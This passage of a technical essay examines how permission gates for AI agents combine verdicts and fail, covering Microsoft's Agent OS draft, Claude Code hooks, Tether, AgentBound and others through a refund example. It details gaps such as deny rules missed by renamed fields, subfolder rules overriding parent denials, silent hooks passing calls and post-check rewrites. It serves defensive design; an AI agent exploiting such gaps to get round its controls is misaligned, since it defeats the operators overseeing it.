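One can reconcile the two sections by stressing the word "unhandled", since a connector that reports an error has handled it. But that doesn't satisfy the broader prohibition in Section 16.1, because nobody has determined whether the refund is permitted when the connector catches the error. Perversely, a programmer who uses Microsoft's error field for connectors as intended also produces the connector that leads to the payment.

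A company can close this gap by changing the default action to deny, which blocks the refund in both cases. But when policy files sit in a hierarchy of folders, the default comes from the most specific file. A subfolder file that omits the setting therefore resets the default to allow, even though it could not override a deny rule from the folder above. The catch-all denial that OASIS recommends doesn't work here if it is written as a rule, because it would match every call at step 1 and the engine would never consult OPA.

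The protection against manipulated file paths may leave a similar gap. If the path in a call leads outside the configured root folder, the engine must not look for policies and must return an empty set. The draft gives no default for an empty set in this mode. In the simpler mode without folders, the default when no policy is loaded must be "allow".

Strands Agents' *Agent Governance Toolkit*, a guide to using Microsoft's toolkit with the Strands framework for building agents, describes the opposite default, which denies any call that matches no policy. A separate setting for errors can deny the call, let it proceed or, by default, raise the error in the program that runs the agent. This gives Strands users a safer starting point, but it doesn't remove the conflict between Sections 14.3 and 16.1 for other products that follow the draft.

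### Deny rules that miss a field

Denying by default doesn't help when a deny rule fails to match but a broader allow rule matches. This can easily happen under Section 5.2 of Microsoft's draft, which requires a condition on a field missing from the call to count as false rather than cause an error.

When a missing field keeps a rule from matching, an allow rule grants no permission, which is cautious, but a deny rule fails to block the action. Suppose one rule denies refunds whose "amount" is above 500, and a lower-priority rule allows refunds in general. If the refund tool calls the figure "total" instead, the deny rule never matches, and the allow rule lets a $900 refund through. Section 16.1 doesn't apply because there was no error, and the default doesn't apply because the allow rule matched.

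Negative conditions are especially risky when a value is missing. Microsoft illustrates its "not equal" operator with a test that the agent's ID is not "admin". A company might use that test in a deny rule to stop every agent except the administrator's. But the ID is an optional field in a tool call. If it is absent, the condition is false and the rule doesn't stop the agent. OASIS recommends avoiding negative rules where possible, partly because they can fail when someone suppresses an attribute.

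XACML's MustBePresent setting can turn a missing field into an error, which leads a deny-biased enforcement point to refuse the action. A condition in Microsoft's draft contains only a field, an operator and a value, so it cannot include such a setting. It is safer for the refund policy to allow refunds of at most 500 and deny everything else by default. A misnamed field then blocks legitimate refunds, and customers are likely to report the problem.

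### How Claude Code's hooks fail

According to Anthropic's *Hooks reference*, a Claude Code hook that finishes normally without any output has made no decision, so its silence does not count as approval. The tool call continues to the normal permission flow, where a permission rule may settle it or Claude Code may ask the user.

Most broken hooks have the same effect as silent ones. The exception is a callback, a function inside a developer's own program, which developers can use as a hook through Anthropic's Agent SDK. A callback that times out before a tool call blocks the call:

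| Kind of hook | Crash or invalid output | Timeout | With onFailure set to "block" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shell command | permission flow | permission flow | both block the call |
| Web request | permission flow | permission flow | both block the call |
| MCP tool | permission flow | permission flow | setting not offered |
| SDK callback | permission flow | blocks the call | both block the call |

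When a failed check sends the call to the permission flow, the failure acts as an abstention. This is not quite failing open, because the user may still refuse the call. But if the user has already approved the tool or turned off permission prompts, there may be nothing left to stop it. Anthropic warns developers not to count on a stalled hook as a gate. The default time limit for a shell command is 600 seconds, so a stalled check can delay a call for ten minutes without affecting whether it runs.

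A check that runs as a shell command returns a number, its exit code, when it ends, and only code 2 reliably blocks the call. Code 1, the usual Unix code for failure, normally counts as an error that doesn't block. So does a mistyped path to the script, which means a typo can disable a check and leave only an error notice in the transcript. On Windows, some failed hooks block the call only if Git Bash, a command-line program, isn't installed.

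The onFailure setting prevents most of these surprises for the hooks that support it. Setting it to "block" stops the tool call if a hook cannot start, returns an unexpected exit code, gets a failed web response, times out or produces invalid output. For callbacks, Anthropic says the session will not start if the installed version of Claude Code does not support the setting.

However, the setting cannot detect an error that the hook hides. If a callback catches its own error and returns an empty object, the result counts as no decision and the call continues. Anthropic therefore advises developers to let errors propagate from a callback that acts as a guard. The connector to OPA had the same flaw. In both systems, error handling can make a failed check look like one that returned no decision.

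The reason reported for a block also affects what the agent does next. Before version 2.1.210, Claude Code told the model that the user had rejected the action when a callback timed out, and unattended sessions stopped to wait for input. It now reports that the hook didn't respond, and the agent continues its turn. Anthropic explains a similar rule, for hooks that control a switch to another model, by saying that a hook "that doesn't answer hasn't approved the switch". The Rust library treats a missing answer as approval.

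### When nobody answers an escalation

A gate that escalates a call to a person may have to wait, because that person may be asleep, on holiday or busy. Microsoft's draft avoids the wait by denying the call immediately. If a policy requires human approval, the first test in the default check blocks every tool call, and the draft doesn't describe how an approval would release one. This is safe, but it makes "requires approval" mean "forbidden" unless a company builds the approval process itself.

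Claude Code also denies a call by default when it cannot ask the user for permission. Anthropic gives the example of a background subagent (a helper that the main agent starts) in a session with no user present. Claude Code first runs any hooks that can answer permission requests on the user's behalf. If no hook returns a decision, it denies the call.

When a program runs Claude Code without a user at the screen, a hook can also return "defer", which ends the agent's turn and leaves the call pending while the program collects an answer elsewhere. The call doesn't run during the wait, which has no time limit, but by default Claude Code deletes the saved session after 30 days. When the program resumes the session, the hook runs again on the same call and can allow it, deny it or defer it again.

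Running the hook again is a useful precaution because an approval can go stale. By the time a manager approves the $900 refund, a colleague may have paid it by hand. An expiry time deals with this more directly. If the request lapses after a few hours, for example, the agent has to propose the refund again under current conditions. The system should also tell the agent that the request expired, not that someone refused it, so that the agent can ask again instead of looking for another route.

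A request that expires should be denied, because the lack of a reply doesn't show what the person would have decided. The risk check escalated the refund because the money would be hard to recover, and that is still true after a few hours without a reply. If silence counted as consent, escalation would only delay the payment. A fraudster could then get a refund by sending the request at night, or along with so many others that the staff could not reach it in time.

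Denial can also do harm. An agent trying to freeze a hijacked customer account may have only minutes, and there may be nobody on duty to approve the request. The company can decide in advance that the agent may freeze an account for up to an hour without approval. The permission then comes from a person who considered the case and set a limit, and the freeze doesn't depend on anyone seeing the request.

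## Combining verdicts that disagree

Gates can disagree even when they all work and return their verdicts in time. On the $900 refund for order 4417, the authorization gate allows, the scope gate denies and the risk gate escalates. Some common combining rules would still approve the refund.

### Seven combining rules

| Rule | How it reaches a decision | Where it works best |
|---|---|---|
| Deny-overrides | One denial blocks the call. | Gates that each guard against a different problem |
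| Allow-overrides | One allow releases the call. | A general ban with a list of exceptions, when one owner writes both |
| Highest priority first | Each verdict has a number, and the highest number decides. | An ordered list of rules that one team maintains |
| Most specific first | The narrowest policy decides, so a policy for one agent beats one for the whole company. | Preferences that a team may adjust for itself, such as how much to log |
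| Most restrictive verdict | The registry ranks all verdicts by strictness, and the strictest decides. | Gates that can escalate as well as allow or deny |
| Majority vote | More than half of the gates must allow the call. | Several model judges answering the same question |
| Weighted score | Each gate returns a number, and the registry compares the weighted average with a threshold. | Weak signals within one risk check, such as the amount and the age of the card |

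If gates can only allow or deny, taking the most restrictive verdict gives the same result as deny-overrides. The two rules differ once a gate can also escalate, because deny-overrides doesn't specify what happens when one gate allows a call and another escalates it. Earlier versions of XACML also have a rule, "only-one-applicable", that treats more than one policy applying to a request as an error. OASIS removes it in the draft of version 4.0. The rule would be impractical for a registry, since several gates apply to most calls by design.

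Each of the seven methods can go wrong. Deny-overrides fails when a gate wrongly denies an action. If the customer did ask for a refund on order 4417 as well, a scope check that only compares order numbers still denies it, and the refund stays blocked even if every other gate allows it.

Allow-overrides has the opposite weakness, because an allow written for a narrow reason can release almost anything. In Microsoft's *Tutorial 01 — Policy Engine*, a sample rule for the Agent OS engine allows any request of 256 tokens or fewer (a token is a word or part of a word). The tutorial doesn't combine this rule with allow-overrides. If a company did, the rule would release the $900 refund whatever the other gates returned, because a refund request is short.

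The same tutorial shows how highest priority first can fail. Its "strict" policy for production denies by default. High-priority rules block two tools, one for running code and one for shell commands, and deny calls that exceed certain limits. Below them, at priority 50, a rule with the action "audit" matches every call that has a tool name, logs it and permits it. The first match decides, so this rule allows every tool call that the rules above it don't stop, including refunds. The default denial applies only to requests without a tool name. The rule's message is "Auditing tool call for compliance", so its author probably meant only to keep a log.

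The most-specific-first rule fails when the author of the narrow policy shouldn't be able to override the broader one. The documentation for kgateway, a gateway that routes web traffic, warns of such a case. A platform team may require authentication on a main route and let tenants manage the smaller routes beneath it. A tenant can then override the authentication requirement with their own policy, using only normal tenant permissions. The platform team can prevent this with a setting that gives the parent's policy precedence.

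Taking the most restrictive verdict requires ranking the verdicts, which can be hard when they do different things. Pathak and Jain (2026), in *Governance-Aware Agent Telemetry for Closed-Loop Enforcement in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, rank them from most to least restrictive as deny, quarantine, flag, and allow. But quarantine in their system cuts off all of an agent's tools, which is more drastic than denying one call. Read literally, their ranking means that if one check returns deny and another returns quarantine, the system only denies the call and the agent keeps its tools. A separate mechanism reduces this problem by stepping up the response as an agent's violations accumulate.

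A majority vote can reduce errors when several judges answer the same question. If three judges are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are unrelated, which is a big assumption, the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time. A majority vote makes little sense when gates answer different questions. For example, when the agent with read-only access proposes to correct a delivery address, the scope and risk checks allow the correction and the authorization check denies it. The correction passes two to one, and the agent edits an order it has no right to edit.

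A weighted score can produce the same result less visibly. Suppose each gate scores a call from 0 (no objection) to 1 (certain violation), and the registry blocks calls that average 0.5 or more. The address correction scores 1 for authorization, 0 for scope and 0.1 for risk. With equal weights the average is 0.37, so the call runs. The designer could give authorization enough weight to reach the threshold alone, but that amounts to deny-overrides for that gate.

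### One refund under Microsoft's four strategies

The draft specification for Agent OS requires every implementation to support four of these rules, which Microsoft calls conflict resolution strategies. Suppose the agent proposes a $900 refund on the correct order, 4471, but to a card that the customer added an hour ago. A rule in the draft can allow, deny or audit a call but can't escalate it, so the company's risk policy simply denies refunds to new cards. The three policies return these verdicts:

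| Policy | Verdict | Priority | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorization | allow | 50 | global |
| Scope | allow | 20 | agent |
| Risk | deny | 10 | tenant |

A higher number means a higher priority. The levels run from global through tenant and organization to a single agent, the most specific. The four strategies then give these results:

| Strategy | Deciding verdict | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Deny-overrides | Risk, the only denial | blocked |
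| Allow-overrides | Authorization, the allow with the highest priority | $900 paid |
| Priority first | Authorization, at priority 50 | $900 paid |
| Most specific wins | Scope, at agent level | $900 paid |

Only deny-overrides blocks the refund, and it isn't the default. The draft makes priority first the default for backward compatibility, and so does the Rust source code on Docs.rs, the Rust documentation site. In the tutorial, Microsoft recommends priority first for systems with a single policy but calls deny-overrides the safest choice for most enterprise deployments. A company that adds a second and third gate without changing the default is therefore using a rule that Microsoft recommends for single-policy systems.

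Changing the numbers is a poor remedy. Raising the risk denial to 60 would block this refund, but the next denial might come from a team that chose 40, and the draft has no common scale for different teams' numbers. The company would have to make every denial outrank every allow, which amounts to maintaining deny-overrides by hand and fails as soon as someone picks the wrong number.

The draft also contradicts itself on this point. Under Section 18.1, a denial from any source blocks the action, so the refund stops. Under Section 13, with the default strategy, an allow with a higher priority overrides the same denial. Section 10.4 covers interceptors, which are checks that run before a tool call, and requires every interceptor in a chain to allow the call. So the same three gates can give opposite results depending on whether a company builds them as interceptors or policies.

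It's safest to set deny-overrides explicitly. The draft requires each resolution to record whether allows and denials conflicted and which verdict won, so a company already running on the default should be able to find any calls that ran despite a denial.

### What the strictest verdict guarantees

Taking the strictest verdict has a property that most of the other rules lack. Rank the verdicts by strictness, with allow as 0, escalate as 1 and deny as 2. If *n* gates return the verdicts *v*₁ to *v*ₙ, the decision is the highest of them:

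*D*ₙ = max(*v*₁, …, *v*ₙ)

Adding another gate gives:

*D*ₙ₊₁ = max(*D*ₙ, *v*ₙ₊₁) ≥ *D*ₙ

Adding a gate never makes the registry's decision less strict, so a call it denied before is still denied, and a call it escalated is now either escalated or denied. The order of the gates doesn't matter, since the highest of several numbers is the same in any order. Installing the same gate twice has the same effect as installing it once. Pathak and Jain prove the results about adding and ordering gates for their own ranking.

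With the other rules, a new gate can release a blocked call:

- Under allow-overrides, any new gate that allows the call releases it.
- Under priority first, the new allow only needs a higher number.
- Under most specific first, it only needs to come from a narrower policy.
- Under a majority vote, two denials against one allow block the call, but two more lenient gates turn that into three votes to two in favor.
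- Under a weighted average, a gate with a low score can pull the average below the threshold.

A plain sum of scores is an exception as long as no score is negative and the threshold stays fixed, because adding a gate then cannot lower the total.

This guarantee lets a team add a gate without studying all the others, because the worst the new gate can do is block or delay legitimate work. It also lets a system accept restrictions from sources it doesn't trust. For instance, when a code repository comes with permission rules, Claude Code applies the deny and ask rules immediately because they can only restrict, but holds back the allow rules until the user trusts the folder, according to Anthropic. A malicious repository could use deny and ask rules to obstruct the agent but not to gain access.

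The ranking also benefits from intermediate responses between allow and deny. When Pathak and Jain removed these responses from their system, the share of legitimate operations it wrongly acted against rose from 1.1% to 8.9%. They traced the increase to borderline cases, which the system then denied outright.

### Required policies and granted ones

The proof assumes that every gate returns a verdict. If every gate abstains and the default is to deny, adding a gate that allows the call will let it run. The policies in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* work this way. The system blocks an action if it can derive a denial from the rules, lets it run if it can derive only an allow, and applies the default if it can derive neither. When the default is to deny, people write allow rules to permit actions that would otherwise be blocked, but a company that adds a gate to tighten its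 controls doesn't expect the gate to permit more.

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026), a system for agents that run shell commands, separates these two kinds of addition. It runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system, works out what the command did from its system calls, and keeps the changes only if the policy permits them.

Tether's policies form a lattice, which here means an ordering by permissiveness in which any two policies have a strict combination and a lenient one. One policy ranks at or below another if the second allows everything that the first allows. The strict combination, "require", allows an action only if both policies allow it. The lenient one, "grant", allows an action if either does. Tether evaluates a policy as follows:

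1. If any of the policy's own rules denies the action, the result so far is deny. If at least one rule allows it and none denies it, the result so far is allow.
2. If none of its own rules matches, the policy uses its default, except that an allow from any granted policy also counts.
3. Every required policy must allow the action as well, whatever the earlier steps produced.

In symbols, with *S* for the current state, *a* for the action and ⊓ for "allow only if both allow":

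*Π*(*S*, *a*) = *Π*_local(*S*, *a*) ⊓ *Π*_req1(*S*, *a*) ⊓ … ⊓ *Π*_reqn(*S*, *a*)

A grant can therefore relax only the default. A refund agent's policy might deny by default and grant a shared policy that allows looking up orders. The agent could then read order 4471, but the grant couldn't undo a denial from the agent's own rules or from a required risk policy. In a registry, each gate should be a required policy with its own rules and default. Adding a gate can then only narrow what the agent may do, even if the new gate allows a great deal.

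Sistla and colleagues proved four properties in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof:

- Adding rules to a policy cannot undo one of its denials.
- No rule, default or grant can bypass a required policy's denial.
- The order in which someone lists the rules and policies makes no difference.
- A denied action leaves the security labels and privileges that Tether tracks unchanged.

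Tether's test policy combined four policies with 24 rules between them. On two benchmarks of coding tasks, it blocked every attack within Tether's scope, but also 2.3% and 5.0% of the harmless runs. The scope excludes attacks that Tether can't trace and those that break no rule about files, networks or privileges. The proofs cover how the policies combine, so they don't protect against a missing rule.

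Kaul, Lan and Gupta (2026), in *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents*, extend the idea to verdicts that come with conditions. Their framework, AgentBound, gets verdicts from three sources. One is the set of rights that someone has delegated to the agent. Another is a "constitution", a list of rules for the agent's behavior that its owner has signed. The last is a contract in which the site that receives the call describes the action's effects, including whether anyone can reverse them. Each source can permit, review or deny the call, and can attach limits and duties. Four invariants govern the result:

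- The most restrictive verdict wins.
- All the limits apply together.
- The duties add up.
- The record of which policy produced each verdict stays intact.

If the delegation caps refunds at $1,000 and the constitution at $500, for example, the cap is $500. In an example from the paper, an advertising agent proposes to launch a campaign. Its delegation permits the launch but the constitution requires a review, so a person has to approve it. Letting duties add up also avoids the problem of ranking deny against quarantine, since a registry can deny the call and quarantine the agent as a separate duty. Kaul and colleagues have designed a benchmark for AgentBound but haven't reported results, so the case for it is still theoretical.

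### Exceptions within a gate, objections between gates

It may seem odd that one denial should outweigh any number of allows, because in ordinary rule-writing a specific permission often overrides a general ban. For example, a company might forbid its agents to issue refunds but let the support agent refund up to $1,000. The company would not want the ban to cancel that exception. Both rules determine whether this agent has the right to issue this refund, and the same owner presumably wrote both, so the exception states more exactly what the owner wants.

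Separate gates check different things, so an allow from one gate means only that the call passed that gate's check. The authorization check, for example, tests only the agent's rights, and its allow is no evidence that order 4417 is the right one. An allow from one gate therefore doesn't contradict a denial from another, and the verdicts don't need to be weighed against each other or put to a vote.

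A gate's denial can be too broad, so some actions need an exception, and that exception belongs in the gate that issues the denial. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* has a sample rule that denies a protected call unless the record contains an approval. With an approval on record, the rule produces no denial for another gate to override. The rule's owner also decides what counts as an approval. If the exception came from another gate's allow, the owner might not know about it.

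Claude Code is stricter than this argument requires. According to Anthropic, it checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and a more specific rule gets no priority. If a user denies all commands that begin with "aws" (the program for controlling Amazon's cloud services), a rule that allows "aws s3 ls" has no effect, even though that command only lists stored files. To permit it, the user has to replace the broad denial with narrower ones. This is inconvenient, but it makes a denial easy to understand because nobody has to look for exceptions elsewhere.

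Only denials for file paths can have exceptions. For example, a user can deny reading every file whose name ends in ".env", then add a line beginning with an exclamation mark to exempt "sample.env". The exception affects only denials that come earlier in the list and from the same source, so a project's settings can't use it to cancel a denial in the company's managed settings. This limit is right because authors should be able to make exceptions only to their own denials.

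When hooks disagree, Anthropic ranks their verdicts in the order deny, defer, ask, allow. The strictest verdict also wins between hooks and rules, so a hook can't allow a call that matches a deny or ask rule, but it can block a call that an allow rule permits. Strands Agents documents policies that follow a similar order, with deny first, then "steer", which gives the agent feedback, and then allow.

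Claude Code makes an exception for mods, which are plugins whose functions run inside the program. A mod returns its verdict after the hooks do. If the computer has no managed settings and the session doesn't use a Team or Enterprise login, the mod can approve a call that a deny rule refuses or a hook has blocked, which is allow-overrides. This may be tolerable for a developer who both wrote the rules and chose the mod, but one careless installation can undo every denial. With managed settings or a Team or Enterprise login, those denials stand by default.

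### Asking the user when rules conflict

*Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to handle exceptions without giving rules numeric priorities. Its system, ConLeash, checks an agent's calls to MCP tools. It describes each call by where the data comes from, where it goes, whether it is sensitive, and what the call does, such as reading or deleting. A rule covers a call if it is at least as broad as the call in all four respects. ConLeash ignores any covering rule that has a narrower covering rule beneath it. If the remaining rules agree, it follows them. If they disagree, or if no rule covers the call, it asks the user.

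Suppose a user has allowed an agent to read and write files in a project folder, but has forbidden it to read files anywhere on the disk. The agent then asks to read a file in the folder, which both rules cover. The permission applies to a smaller area, but the prohibition applies to fewer actions, so neither rule is more specific overall and ConLeash asks the user. If the prohibition had covered both reading and writing, the permission would have been more specific, and ConLeash would have allowed the call. In Claude Code, a denial for the whole disk would block the call in both cases.

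Users can also set prohibitions in plain language, such as never sending files from outside the project to external recipients. ConLeash turns these into denials that no permission can override. It therefore has two layers, one that allows exceptions among a user's everyday permissions and one that applies deny-overrides to the prohibitions.

The researchers tested the system on 984 recorded or constructed sequences of calls. It let 98.3% of harmless calls through without a prompt and caught 99.4% of calls that went beyond what the user had permitted. In 50 real agent sessions, it caught 278 of 291 such calls (95.5%). In a user study, 15 of 16 people preferred it to the alternative. These figures are for the whole system, so they don't show how well the rule for conflicts works by itself.

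Asking the user makes sense here because the user set all the rules and can say which one they meant. In a company, though, the authorization limits may come from finance and the risk rules from the fraud team. A support worker who started the agent has no authority over either set of rules, so asking them to settle the conflict would give them a power that neither team granted.

### Emergencies and human approvals

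An emergency is perhaps the most tempting reason to let an allow override a denial. Suppose thieves are emptying customer accounts, and an agent proposes to freeze 500 of them. The risk check denies any action affecting more than 50 accounts. Under deny-overrides, the freeze would stay blocked even if an "emergency" policy returned allow.

Under allow-overrides, the freeze would go through, but so would a freeze on the wrong 500 accounts, or one by an agent that has no right to freeze anything. The emergency justifies accepting more risk, but the system should still check whose accounts these are, so the emergency should change only the risk check's limit. An on-call manager could declare an emergency that raises the limit to 1,000 accounts for an hour, while the authorization and scope checks continue as usual. KAIJU's explicit override is similar, since it raises only the task's ceiling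 on impact. The company has to build the emergency exception beforehand, because editing a policy during a theft may take too long.

A person's approval raises a similar problem. Suppose the read-only agent again proposes to correct a delivery address, and a staff member approves it. In AgentBound, the correction still doesn't run, because Kaul and colleagues treat the approval as fulfilling a duty to have the action reviewed, not as changing the agent's rights.

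The approval button may not check whether the person who clicked has the right to extend the agent's access. Someone who has that right can grant the agent permission for this one correction, and the authorization check will then allow it. The grant also records who extended the agent's rights and for how long. This extra step can look like bureaucracy, especially if the person who clicked could have corrected the address themselves. AgentBound's rule adds little work if a grant takes a minute, but staff will look for ways around the gate if it takes a week, so a company that adopts the rule should also make one-time grants easy.

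A registry therefore shouldn't ask anyone to approve a call that another gate has denied. In the refund on order 4417, the risk check escalates and the scope check denies. An approval couldn't release the payment, so requesting one would only waste a reviewer's time. When two gates escalate the same call, one approval may not be enough, because the reviewer for one gate's concern may have no authority over the other's. A policy can specify who must approve a call. In an example from Microsoft, a shared policy holds requests to outside websites until the platform team's on-call staff approve them.

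### Denials from a higher level

Large organizations often write policies at several levels, so they have to decide whether a team may relax a company-wide ban. In the folder hierarchy of Agent OS, a policy file in a subfolder can replace a rule from above by using the same name and marking its own rule as an override. Microsoft's *ADR 0014*, a design decision record from April 2026, makes an exception when the parent's rule is a denial, in which case the engine drops the replacement and logs a warning. Without this exception, a team could cancel a company-wide ban by giving its own rule a higher priority. The exception also makes the system less flexible, because a team with a good reason to relax a ban has to get the company-level policy changed.

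In the draft specification's example, the top-level file has a rule named "no-delete" that denies deletions at priority 200. A development team's file has a rule with the same name that allows deletions at priority 300. The engine drops the team's rule, so deletions stay blocked.

But the protection depends on the rule's name. If the team calls its rule "dev-may-delete" instead, the merging steps in Section 11.1 of the Microsoft draft add it to the list as a new rule, and the engine sorts the list by priority. The team's rule, at priority 300, comes first and matches, so the deletion runs. Section 11.2 states that a child rule must not override a parent's denial, which could be read as forbidding this result, but nothing in the merging steps prevents it.

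A team can also avoid the parent's rules by putting the setting "inherit: false" in its file. The engine then loads no policies from the folders above, so the company's denials no longer apply. In its guide to folder-level policies, Microsoft compares this to a setting in ESLint, a program that checks code style, but ignoring a parent folder's ban on deletions is more dangerous than ignoring its style rules. The claim in *ADR 0014* that no subfolder can weaken the company's limits therefore holds only if the company controls who can edit the files in subfolders.

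Claude Code has neither gap between its settings files. If any level denies a tool, no other level can allow it, whatever the rules' names or priorities. Even a lower level's denial overrides a higher level's permission, so a user can block a tool that the project allows. Agent OS could get the same result by evaluating each level separately and applying deny-overrides to the results, much as Tether does with required policies.

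A company might instead compare policies before it deploys them. The draft defines when one policy object is "stricter than" another, and in the tutorial Microsoft suggests using this as an automatic check. The test compares limits such as the maximum number of tokens and tool calls, but for blocked patterns (text that a call may not contain) it compares only their number. Suppose the old policy blocks "rm -rf" and "drop table", which delete files and database tables. If a new policy blocks "apple" and "pear" instead and lowers the token limit by one, it counts as stricter, although it no longer stops either command.

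The test also leaves out the list of allowed tools, so a policy that permits every tool can count as stricter than one that permits only web searches and reading files. Tether's definition avoids both errors, because policy A is at least as strict as policy B only if B allows everything A allows. This can be difficult to check for every possible action, but for simple lists it is enough to check that the new policy keeps every old blocked pattern and adds no allowed tool. The check has to treat an empty list of allowed tools as permitting every tool, as Agent OS does.

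## Order of checks, rewritten actions and sequences of actions

A combining rule works only on the verdicts it receives. It doesn't test whether they all concern the same version of the call, or whether they still hold when the call runs.

### Stopping at the first denial or running every gate

Under deny-overrides, one denial is enough to block the action, so a registry can run its gates one after another and stop at the first denial. The Open Agent Passport does this. Claude Code runs all matching hooks in parallel and then merges their verdicts.

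Stopping early saves less than one might expect, because a call that every gate allows still has to go through all of them. Suppose a rule gate takes 5 milliseconds and denies 4% of calls, while a model judge takes 2,000 milliseconds and denies 5%. If the rule gate goes first, the average time per call is:

5 + 0.96 × 2,000 = 1,925 milliseconds

If the judge goes first, the average is:

2,000 + 0.95 × 5 ≈ 2,005 milliseconds

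The better order saves about 4% of the time and a similar share of the judge's fees. It saves more when the registry denies many calls, for example during an attack. Running both gates at once takes 2,000 milliseconds.

Stopping early leaves an incomplete record. If the scope check denies the refund on order 4417 and the registry stops there, the log doesn't show that the risk check would have escalated it. Suppose the company later loosens the scope check because it blocks too many legitimate refunds. The company can't use the log to find out which of the previously blocked refunds another gate would still deny or escalate.

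*From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents EBL-Core, a specification for approving high-risk actions such as payments. It ranks six kinds of failure, starting with malformed requests, mismatches with what the user authorized, policy breaches and missing evidence. The highest-ranked failure becomes the official reason for a denial, and the full record can list the others too. Because the ranking is fixed, two programs give the same reason for the same denial. During development, two parts of the researchers' own software disagreed over whether a request with an empty target was malformed or merely outside the user's instructions.

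A company can get most of both benefits by blocking the call at the first denial and then running the remaining automatic gates only to log their results. It should wait for all the automatic gates to finish before escalating a call to a person, because one of them may deny the call.

### When the order changes the decision

The order of the checks affects only speed and cost if the registry takes the strictest verdict, every gate examines the same call and the same records, and no gate changes anything that another gate uses.

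The order of checks can change the outcome if the registry stops at the first verdict other than allow. If the scope check runs first on order 4417, it denies the refund. If the risk check runs first, it escalates, the registry stops, and a manager who hasn't read the ticket may approve the refund. The registry can safely stop on a denial, since no later verdict could be stricter, but not on an escalation.

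Order also matters when a gate uses something up. Suppose the authorization check deducts $900 from the agent's daily limit as soon as it allows a refund, and the scope check then denies that refund. The limit has shrunk even though no money was refunded, and after enough such cases the authorization check will deny legitimate refunds. Running the scope check first would avoid this. A more reliable fix is to return the $900 to the limit whenever the call doesn't run.

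### When a gate rewrites the call

Some gates change a call instead of only judging it, for example by removing a password from a message. Suppose the agent proposes a $900 refund on the correct order, 4471, to the card the customer paid with. The risk check allows it. Another gate then finds that the card has expired and substitutes the customer's current card, which someone added an hour ago. The risk check would have escalated a refund to a new card, but it ran before the substitution, so the refund goes through without any gate having approved the final call.

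Claude Code's hooks can rewrite a call's arguments in this way. The hooks run in parallel, so a hook that checks the call examines the agent's version, not another hook's edit. If several hooks rewrite the same call, the last one to finish takes effect, and Anthropic warns that the order is unpredictable. The same proposal could run with different arguments each time. Anthropic advises against letting more than one hook modify the same tool's input. This prevents conflicting edits, but a checking hook can still approve the original call while a single editing hook changes it.

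Claude Code has a partial remedy in auto mode, where a server reviews the calls that Claude proposes. According to Anthropic, if a hook changes a call without returning a decision of its own, Claude Code can deny the changed call, because the server reviewed only what Claude wrote. The process then continues as follows:

1. Claude can issue the changed call again as its own proposal.
2. The server reviews this new version.
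3. If Claude has repeated the changed input exactly in its next response, the hook runs again. It can still deny the call or send it to the user.
4. Claude Code drops any further edit from the hook, so the version that runs is the one the server reviewed.

Dropping the second edit is essential because the hook could otherwise change the call again after every review. But in the sessions for which Anthropic documents this process, many hooks can change shell commands and file edits without triggering the denial, so a company shouldn't rely on the denial to catch every rewrite.

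A registry can avoid the problem by running all the gates that edit before any that judge. The software then freezes the call, so every judging gate examines the same text. If a later gate still needs a change, it can deny the call and give a reason, and the agent can propose a corrected version. EBL-Core takes this approach. Any change to an action, including filling in a missing detail, creates a new candidate that has to go through the whole decision again.

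### The gap between check and execution

Even if nobody edits an approved call, the facts behind the approval can change before it runs. Suppose the gates correctly approve a $900 refund on order 4471 at 10:00. At 10:02 a colleague refunds the same order by hand, and at 10:03 the agent's call runs, so the customer receives $1,800.

Fernandez (2026), in *Atomic Decision Boundaries*, analyses this gap mathematically. Let *s* be the state of the system when the gate decides, *a* the proposed action, and Adm(*s*, *a*) a statement that is true if the rules permit *a* in state *s*. In what Fernandez calls a split system, the decision and the action are separate steps, and another event *e* can occur between them:

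*s* → decide on *a* → *e* → *s*′ → run *a*

If *e* is the colleague's refund, Adm(*s*, *a*) is true and Adm(*s*′, *a*) is false. The system runs *a* anyway, because it relies on the decision it recorded in *s*.

Fernandez proves that every split system allows such a sequence if outside events can occur at any point between the two steps and at least one of them can make an approved action inadmissible. The theorem follows largely from these assumptions, so it is not very surprising. It is more useful for ruling out remedies. A more detailed policy doesn't help, because the gate already gave the correct verdict on the facts it had. A live data feed shortens the gap, but the data can still change after the gate reads them. Checking again just before execution has the same weakness, since something can happen between the second check and the payment.

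The remedy is to make the final check and the change a single step that nothing can interrupt. A database can do this with a transaction, or with a lock that the software takes before the check and releases after the change. In the refund example, the shop's database could record the payment only if the refunded total on order 4471 is still zero. If the colleague refunds the order first, the agent's refund fails.

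By this standard, most gates leave a gap. Fernandez classifies OPA and Cedar as split systems because they return a decision and another program carries out the action. A hook in an agent framework has the same structure. Fernandez acknowledges that such gates can still be useful. The gap is harmless if nothing else can change the relevant facts, and a gap of a few milliseconds rarely matters on a quiet system.

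Human approval creates a much longer gap, since a manager may take hours to answer an escalation. Fernandez proves that escalation only moves the problem to the moment the approval takes effect, when the software must test the call against the current state and run it as a single step. Running the hook again on a deferred call, as Claude Code does, therefore shortens the gap but doesn't close it.

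A registry often can't close the gap alone, because the money moves in another company's system. The payment service then has to help, for instance by accepting a refund request only if nobody has already refunded the order.

### Approving one exact call

EBL-Core, which builds on Fernandez's work, adds a way to keep an approval attached to the call that someone approved. Its worked example is a transfer of digital currency, but the method fits the refund on order 4471:

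1. The agent fills in every detail that affects the payment: the order, the amount, the currency and the card. It can't leave "the customer's card" for later software to interpret.
2. The software computes a digest of the call, which is a short code that changes if any of these details change.
3. The gates decide. The software records the decision together with the digest, the policy versions, the evidence and a period of validity.
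4. If the decision is allow, a separate component issues a grant, which is permission to make this payment once.
5. When the agent uses the grant, the payment interface checks all the conditions again, marks the grant as used and pays, in one uninterruptible step.

Write *x* for the approved call, *x*′ for the call that arrives at the payment interface, *g* for the grant, and *t* for the current time. The payment goes through only if:

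digest(*x*′) = digest(*x*)

*t*₁ ≤ *t* ≤ *t*₂

state(*g*) = issued

and the policies and evidence behind the decision still hold. These conditions deal with different changes after the approval:

| What happens after the approval | Why the payment fails |
|---|---|
| The agent changes the order from 4471 to 4417. | The digest differs. |
| The manager's approval expires overnight. | The period of validity has ended. |
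| A colleague refunds the order by hand. | The recorded facts are out of date. |
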